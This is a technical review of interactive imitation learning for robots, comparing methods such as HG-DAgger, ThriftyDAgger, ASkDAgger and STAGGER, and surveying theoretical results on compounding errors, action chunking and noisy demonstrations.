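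Spencer and colleagues tested EIL with a human expert and a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger avoided collisions consistently after 223 samples of expert control and EIL after 311, while behavior cloning still hadn't learned to avoid them after 1,680. After all 24 training rounds, however, HG-DAgger's policy steered more jerkily, scoring 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's data, which consist largely of abrupt rescues.

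EIL uses more of the time a person spends watching, but it doesn't shorten that time. It also depends on people stepping in at consistent moments, because it learns from their timing. The human in the car test had trained to be very consistent. In a simulated racing game where a neural network judged similar situations inconsistently, both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

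### Calling the human only when needed

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) designed *ThriftyDAgger* so that the human would not have to watch the learner. The program calls the human when the learner's uncertainty or the estimated risk of failing the task is high. The user sets a budget for how often this should happen. With a budget of 1 percent, the program calls for help in states whose uncertainty or risk would rank in the top 1 percent of those the learner has already visited. It returns control to the learner once the learner's action is close to the human's and the predicted risk is low.

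The budget limits how often ThriftyDAgger requests an intervention, but not how long each one lasts. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder while a person gave corrections by keyboard. Over 10,000 training steps, ThriftyDAgger requested 84 interventions, and the human using HG-DAgger made 124. But ThriftyDAgger's interventions were much longer and took 4,153 human actions in total, compared with 1,705 for HG-DAgger.

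Hoque and colleagues define the human's burden as

burden = number of handovers × (cost of one handover + actions per intervention).

By this formula, ThriftyDAgger was less of a burden than HG-DAgger only if each handover was as much work for the human as about 61 extra actions. But the formula omits the burden of watching, which ThriftyDAgger is meant to remove.

ThriftyDAgger's learner then completed the task alone in 73 of 100 tests, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for both SafeDAgger and behavior cloning. It had trained on about 56 percent more human actions than HG-DAgger's learner, so better timing may not fully explain its higher success rate. On a block-stacking task, it again used more human actions than HG-DAgger but succeeded less often, 52 times compared with 56.

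In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. With the methods that request help, they played a memory card game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing. The table gives the averages per session.

| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
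| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198.0 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 219.5 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179.4 | 33.0 |

Participants also rated their mental demand and frustration, and both were lower with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. These ratings support the complaint about frequent handovers, since participants found SafeDAgger's constant interruptions frustrating. But nobody in the study labeled rollouts as the original DAgger requires, so the ratings don't measure how tiring that labeling is.

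Watching three robots at once is also a hard test for HG-DAgger, and someone supervising one robot might rate it differently. Humans and robots completed the tasks together, so the completed tasks don't show which method trained the best learner. ThriftyDAgger frees people to do something else between requests for help, but they have to stay available and take over at moments they didn't choose.

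### Approving plans and adding noise

Some queries don't require the human teacher to produce an action. In *ASkDAgger* (2025), when the learner is uncertain, it displays its plan, for example by marking where it will pick up an object and where it will put it. If the teacher approves the plan, it becomes a training example. If the plan is wrong, the teacher marks the correct one and may also relabel the mistake as a correct example of a different command. For instance, if the command was to insert a red bolt and the learner planned to take a yellow one, the plan can be relabeled "insert the yellow bolt."

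The user also chooses what share of the learner's failures the queries should catch. In the robot experiments the target was 90 percent, and the program made additional queries at random 20 percent of the time to check states in which the learner was confident. These random queries would catch about 20 percent of the failures that the uncertainty threshold missed, so the threshold had to catch only 87.5 percent (0.875 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.9).

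On four simulated sorting and packing tasks, ASkDAgger's learners matched or beat those trained with SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and a simpler active version of DAgger, and needed far fewer corrections made from scratch. ASkDAgger's learners did especially well with objects that the training commands had never mentioned, because some relabeled mistakes involved those objects. A real robot arm learned to insert bolts into a model engine from 150 examples, and most of the later ones were approved plans.

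A teacher who approves plans doesn't have to guess how far to push a joystick, as the drone pilots did. But this works only if the robot makes a few large decisions and can wait for an answer, because a person can't approve several steering commands a second. The teacher must also be able to tell from the plan whether it will succeed. The researchers left a study of mental load for later.

In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) try to get more training data from each intervention. Their method keeps HG-DAgger's live takeovers and later adds artificial recoveries around the recorded ones. A program shifts the robot slightly off the recorded path and computes a smooth motion back to it, so the human doesn't have to demonstrate these recoveries.

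The shifts should resemble the learner's own errors. To find their directions, Wang and Kantor compare the learner's predicted actions with the expert's along the recording, which gives a covariance matrix Σ. To find their size, they run the learner in simulation while pulling it toward the recorded path with varying strength, and from its deviations they estimate the error W it would settle at without the pull. The noise then has the covariance

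(‖W‖² / tr Σ) × Σ,

where tr Σ, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, is the total variance. The scaling keeps the pattern of the errors and sets their total variance to ‖W‖².

In a simulated task with a three-jointed arm, behavior cloning succeeded 68.0 percent of the time. HG-DAgger succeeded 79.9 percent of the time after one round of interventions and 87.3 percent after five, and the added noise raised these rates to 82.0 and 89.3 percent. The learner did better after two rounds with noise than after four without it, so the method could save a person a good deal of work. Noise of a well-chosen fixed size did equally well, which suggests that the calibration helps mainly by avoiding a search for the right size.

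In a more realistic simulation of reaching for an engine lever, HG-DAgger barely improved on behavior cloning's 58.0 percent, while the calibrated version reached 68.8 percent after one round and 63.4 percent after two. These averages come from only three runs and have standard errors of more than four points. The expert in both tasks was a path-planning program that could intervene just before a collision. No one has tested whether the method would work as well with a person's late and uneven interventions, and someone would still have to watch the robot while it collects the data.

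## Mathematical results on compounding errors and the value of querying

The 2011 theorems gave a clear reason to query the expert, because the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's could grow quadratically with the horizon T under behavior cloning, but only linearly under DAgger. In 2024, Foster and colleagues proved that behavior cloning can also achieve linear growth, without queries. Researchers since then have mostly accepted the proof and debated its assumptions.

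### A bound without the quadratic term

Foster and colleagues assume a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same state, and realizability, meaning that the learner's policy class Π contains the expert's policy. The learner trains with the logarithmic loss: if it gives probability q to the action the expert took, it pays log(1/q). Language models train with the same loss. Performance is now a reward instead of a cost, and regret means the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

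regret ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations (complete expert rollouts), |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and R is the most reward a rollout can earn. The user chooses δ, the accepted probability that the bound fails because of an unlucky set of demonstrations. The horizon H doesn't appear in the bound, but R can depend on it. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with H. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, then R = 1 and the bound doesn't grow with H. In this notation, DAgger's bound is of order μH·log|Π|/n, where μ is the recovery cost, so when R = H it is no better than the bound above unless μ is well below 1.

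The proof bounds regret using whole rollouts instead of single steps. Let p be the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once during a rollout. The learner earns the same reward as the expert unless they disagree, in which case it loses at most R, so the regret is at most Rp. The value of p is the same whichever of them is in control, because both visit the same states until the first disagreement. Expert demonstrations are therefore enough to estimate p, even though they never show what happens after a mistake.

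The last step is easiest to see when every policy in the class is deterministic. A policy with disagreement probability p matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). The chance that any of the |Π| policies has a disagreement probability of at least p and still matches every demonstration is therefore at most |Π|e^(−pn), and setting this equal to δ gives p = log(|Π|/δ)/n. With a million policies, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner's disagreement probability is at most 1.8 percent with 99 percent probability, so if R is 100, the learner loses at most 1.8. The logarithmic loss extends the argument to learners that choose actions at random, with a larger constant.

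The older T²ε bound is still correct. It takes the per-step error rate ε as given, and the junction example nearly reaches it. The problem came from combining the bound with an estimate of ε after n demonstrations. That estimate is tight when a learner that errs in a rollout errs at almost every step, so that ε is about p. The T²ε bound is tight when the learner errs once and loses all its reward, so that ε is only p/H. Since no learner can do both, multiplying the two worst cases adds a factor of H that no learner in this setting incurs.

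Foster and colleagues also proved that no method, including interactive ones, can beat a regret of order H/n in general, even with a recovery cost of 1 and only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. In an invented example, each rollout has a 1/n chance of taking place entirely on ice, where each wrong action costs 1. After n rollouts, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the learner has never seen ice and so could not query the expert about it. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess costs H in one rollout out of n, an average of H/n per rollout.

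The experiments used Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and the Atari game BeamRider, with horizons from 50 to 500 and rewards rescaled so that the expert averaged 1. For a given number of demonstrations, regret hardly changed in Walker2d as the horizon grew and fell slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more labels. Regret rose in two other tasks, slightly in a simple driving game and more in one where a language model had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the expert's policy, which had to become more complex as the task got longer. The learner always had the same network architecture as the expert, so realizability held by design. These tests support the claim about the horizon, but they included no DAgger learner for comparison, so they provide little evidence about whether queries would have helped.

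### Exceptions to the bound

If the learner has a separate policy for each time step, the number of possible policies is the product of the choices at each step, so log|Π| grows in proportion to H. With R = H, the bound for behavior cloning is then quadratic in H again, while DAgger's grows as μH. Rajaraman and colleagues proved this gap in 2020 and 2021 for problems small enough to store the policy as a table with an entry for every state and step. They also found linear growth without queries for linear policies shared across steps. Foster and colleagues point out that nearly all practical work uses one policy for all steps, so the case where DAgger has a proven advantage is rare.

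They constructed two more cases, which they call somewhat contrived. In a two-step task, the expert's first move follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to fix at the second step. Behavior cloning has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can learn just the fix. The other case adds a state that the expert never visits, where querying the expert would immediately reveal which policy it is following. A learner that deliberately goes there and queries the expert needs very few rollouts. DAgger doesn't seek out such states, so it does no better than behavior cloning.

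The most important exception for the earlier experiments is misspecification, when realizability fails. Suppose the best policy in the class still errs on a fraction ε of the expert's states. Behavior cloning that simply minimizes the number of mistakes can then lose as much as RHε, which matches the quadratic bound when R = H. Foster and colleagues obtain a horizon-free bound for this case only under a stricter measure of misspecification, which compares whole rollouts. The linear controller in the kart game is unlikely to have matched a human driver exactly, so DAgger's success there doesn't conflict with the new theorem.

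### Counting labels instead of demonstrations

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, object that the lower bound measures labeling effort in rollouts and treats each one as fully labeled. In the icy-road example, the learner gains as much from one label as from H labels, and an interactive method can stop after requesting one.

Their algorithm STAGGER, short for State-wise DAgger, does this. In each round it runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the rollout, asks the expert for the right action there, and updates the policy. After N rounds, the final learner picks one of the N policies at random at the start of each rollout. For a deterministic expert and a realizable class of B policies, its regret is of order

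μH · log B / N,

where N is now the number of queries. Let C be the price of a query relative to one label in an ordinary demonstration. The money for N queries would then buy CN/H demonstrations, and the bound of Foster and colleagues for that many is of order RH·log B/(CN). STAGGER's bound is smaller if C is much less than R/μ.

Suppose R = 1,000, μ = 10 and H = 1,000, with a budget of 10,000 queries. Ignoring constants, STAGGER's bound is log B. If a query costs the same as an ordinary label (C = 1), the same budget buys 10 demonstrations, and behavior cloning's bound is 100 log B. At C = 20, it buys 200 demonstrations, and the bound falls to 5 log B. The two methods' bounds are equal at C = 100, which is R/μ. If a mistake can't be repaired, μ is as large as R, and STAGGER has no advantage even at C = 1.

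The calculation leaves out the 10,000 rollouts that STAGGER needs for its 10,000 labels. Li and Zhang assume that rollouts are free, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a road. C could also be high for human experts, because with STAGGER they label single states in isolation, and people had trouble labeling even when they could watch the whole rollout.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four walking and running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D), with trained policies as experts and 1,000 steps per rollout. With half as many labels, it matched or beat behavior cloning on several tasks, though the gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper. The theory covers discrete actions and these tasks have continuous ones, so the experiments don't test the theorem directly. The label budgets were also tiny. A follow-up on the same tasks used 400 labels for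 Ant and Hopper and 1,200 for the other two, so behavior cloning saw less than half a demonstration on the first pair and slightly more than one on the second. STAGGER spread its labels over hundreds of rollouts, and some of its advantage may come from that variety rather than from labeling the learner's own states.

The follow-up tested WARM-STAGGER, which first discards every policy that contradicts a set of recorded demonstrations and then queries as STAGGER does. Li and Zhang illustrate its advantage with an expert who walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal. Sometimes the expert moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area that the expert never enters. A learner that hasn't learned the way out stays there. Behavior cloning gets no data from the rest area, and STAGGER keeps falling off the cliff before it can learn much else. WARM-STAGGER learns the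 edge from demonstrations and the way out of the rest area from a few queries. In this example it provably matches the expert, while the other two methods still fail at a much higher labeling cost. On the MuJoCo tasks, WARM-STAGGER did better than both when a query cost twice as much as a demonstration label and the share of demonstrations was well chosen.

### Continuous actions

The proof by Foster and colleagues depends on p, the chance of any disagreement during a rollout. If the action is a steering angle, the learner will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, so p is nearly 1 and the bound is useless. The learner can only be expected to come close, and then it matters whether small deviations shrink or grow during the rollout.

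Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that compounding errors can grow exponentially with the horizon H, even in stable systems. Their first theorem assumes that the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially fast, both when nobody acts and when the expert does. The learner's policy must be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any randomness in its actions must come from noise with the same distribution in every state. Under these conditions, there are tasks in which the learner's error in its own rollouts is at least of order 1.05^H times the error that can be achieved on the expert's states, up to a cap. For H = 200, that factor is about 17,000.

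Errors can grow even in a stable system. The proof uses two possible systems that are stable if left alone, each with an expert that keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations look the same because the experts never move in the direction where the systems differ. The learner has to copy the expert in the directions it has seen and choose a response, a number a, for the unseen one. For one choice of constants, each step multiplies a deviation in the unseen direction by 1.5 + a in the first system and by −0.875 + a in the second. These factors are 2.375 apart, so for any a, at least one has an absolute value of at least 1.1875. After 50 steps, a small deviation could be more than 5,000 times as large. Doing nothing at all would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

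A different theorem doesn't require the uncontrolled system to be stable or restrict the learner's policy. The system may be unstable without control, like a balanced pole, but the expert still stabilizes it. For some such tasks, every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations has exponential error, even if its policy is random, abrupt or dependent on the whole history.

Both results apply only to non-interactive methods. They don't prove that DAgger would succeed, but in the construction with two systems, one query about a state in the unseen direction would distinguish the two experts. These results are a better argument for queries than the old quadratic bound, because no method can recover the missing information about the unstable systems from the same demonstrations. However, Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that behavior cloning avoids exponential error if the expert's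 states are spread out enough, so the missing information doesn't have to come from queries.

### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyzed two ways around these results that need no queries. The first is action chunking, in which the learner observes the state once and then executes several actions without observing it again (open-loop execution). If the uncontrolled system is stable, deviations shrink during a chunk, while a learner that reacted at every step might amplify them. If the chunks are long enough and the learned policy is stable in the system it was designed for, the error in the learner's own rollouts stays within a constant factor of its error on the expert's data, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows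 only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

On a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate considerably. Predicting several actions but executing only the first was not enough. Low-level controllers on such an arm correct small position errors, which makes the system stable. Chunking ruined performance on HalfCheetah, which has no such controllers.

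For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations and record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off course mostly in the directions where errors would grow fastest, and the expert's responses show how to recover. If the expert stabilizes the system and the dynamics and policies are smooth, training on an equal mix of noisy and clean demonstrations makes error grow at most linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. This method did about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah and sometimes better on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated queries aren't necessary, but they leave open how much queries would help.

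Noisy demonstrations also avoid part of the problem with human labels, because the machine responds to the person's commands as they drive it. But the noise adds errors to those commands. In one of the HalfCheetah tests, it shifted each motor command by roughly a tenth of its full range, and few people would accept errors that large in a car on a public road.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, questioned whether chunking helps mainly by limiting compounding errors. They suspected that it helps because demonstrators rely on memory. A person may pause, or realign a part three times before inserting it, and the last two camera frames don't show how long the pause has lasted or which attempt this is. A policy that sees only those frames can get stuck repeating itself, and committing to a long chunk of actions makes this less likely.

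Zeng and colleagues used HG-DAgger to test the two explanations for why long chunks work, on a simulated task of screwing a leg into a table. If long chunks work by reducing compounding error, they should be less necessary once the learner has trained on corrections of its own failures. The experiment started from 200 demonstrations and added three rounds of 40 corrections each. When the scripted expert relied on hidden memory, the best chunk length didn't change noticeably. When the expert used only what the learner could see, the best length became slightly shorter. Removing the expert's reliance on memory had a much larger effect on the best length than the corrections did, and the learner then did best when it took a new observation after every action.

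HG-DAgger fixed missed insertions, but the learner still realigned the leg repeatedly because the corrections came from an expert with the same hidden memory. Compounding error mattered more with only 100 demonstrations, when even the learner trained by the memoryless expert did best with chunks of four actions. The corrections covered a single task, and people chose when to intervene after watching a failed rollout, so the test is narrower than live use of HG-DAgger. It still shows a kind of failure that further corrections may not remove.

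### Experts who see more than the learner

Hidden memory can give an expert information the learner lacks. More commonly, the expert reads the exact state from a simulator while the learner sees only images, as with SafeDAgger. Realizability then fails even if the learner's network is very large, because the expert can take different actions in states that produce the same image.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied this arrangement in simulated walking and running tasks for a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The experts saw the simulator's full state, and the learners saw the last three images. As the horizon rose from 50 to 450 steps, with rewards rescaled to remove the effect of longer rollouts, behavior cloning's shortfall grew strongly and DAgger's grew more weakly. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks when the learner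 could represent the expert, so Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification, rather than a shortage of demonstrations, may be the more basic reason behavior cloning gets worse as the horizon grows.

The suggestion fits both sets of results, but it is based on comparing two papers that used different experts, tasks and training losses. Running the same tasks with an expert limited to the same images would be a more direct test.

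DAgger can't supply information that the images don't contain. Song and colleagues prove this with a model in which each image is misleading with probability δ. If the true state changes completely at random from one step to the next, earlier images don't help identify it. The learner then risks a wrong action at every step, and over H steps the difference between its behavior and the expert's is at least of order δH, up to a cap. This holds for every policy the learner could have, so more queries to the expert can't lower this bound. If the state changes predictably, the learner can combine several images to identify it, and the unavoidable part of the error no longer grows with H.

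The experiments followed this pattern. Without random disturbances, DAgger performed best on all three tasks, ahead of behavior cloning on the dog and the humanoid and ahead of reinforcement learning from images. When Song and colleagues added motor noise, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger at the higher noise levels, and giving DAgger more images didn't close the gap. Learners earned higher rewards when they imitated experts trained with more motor noise than the task contained, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. Those experts acted more similarly in similar states, so a learner that confused two such states was less likely to choose the wrong action.
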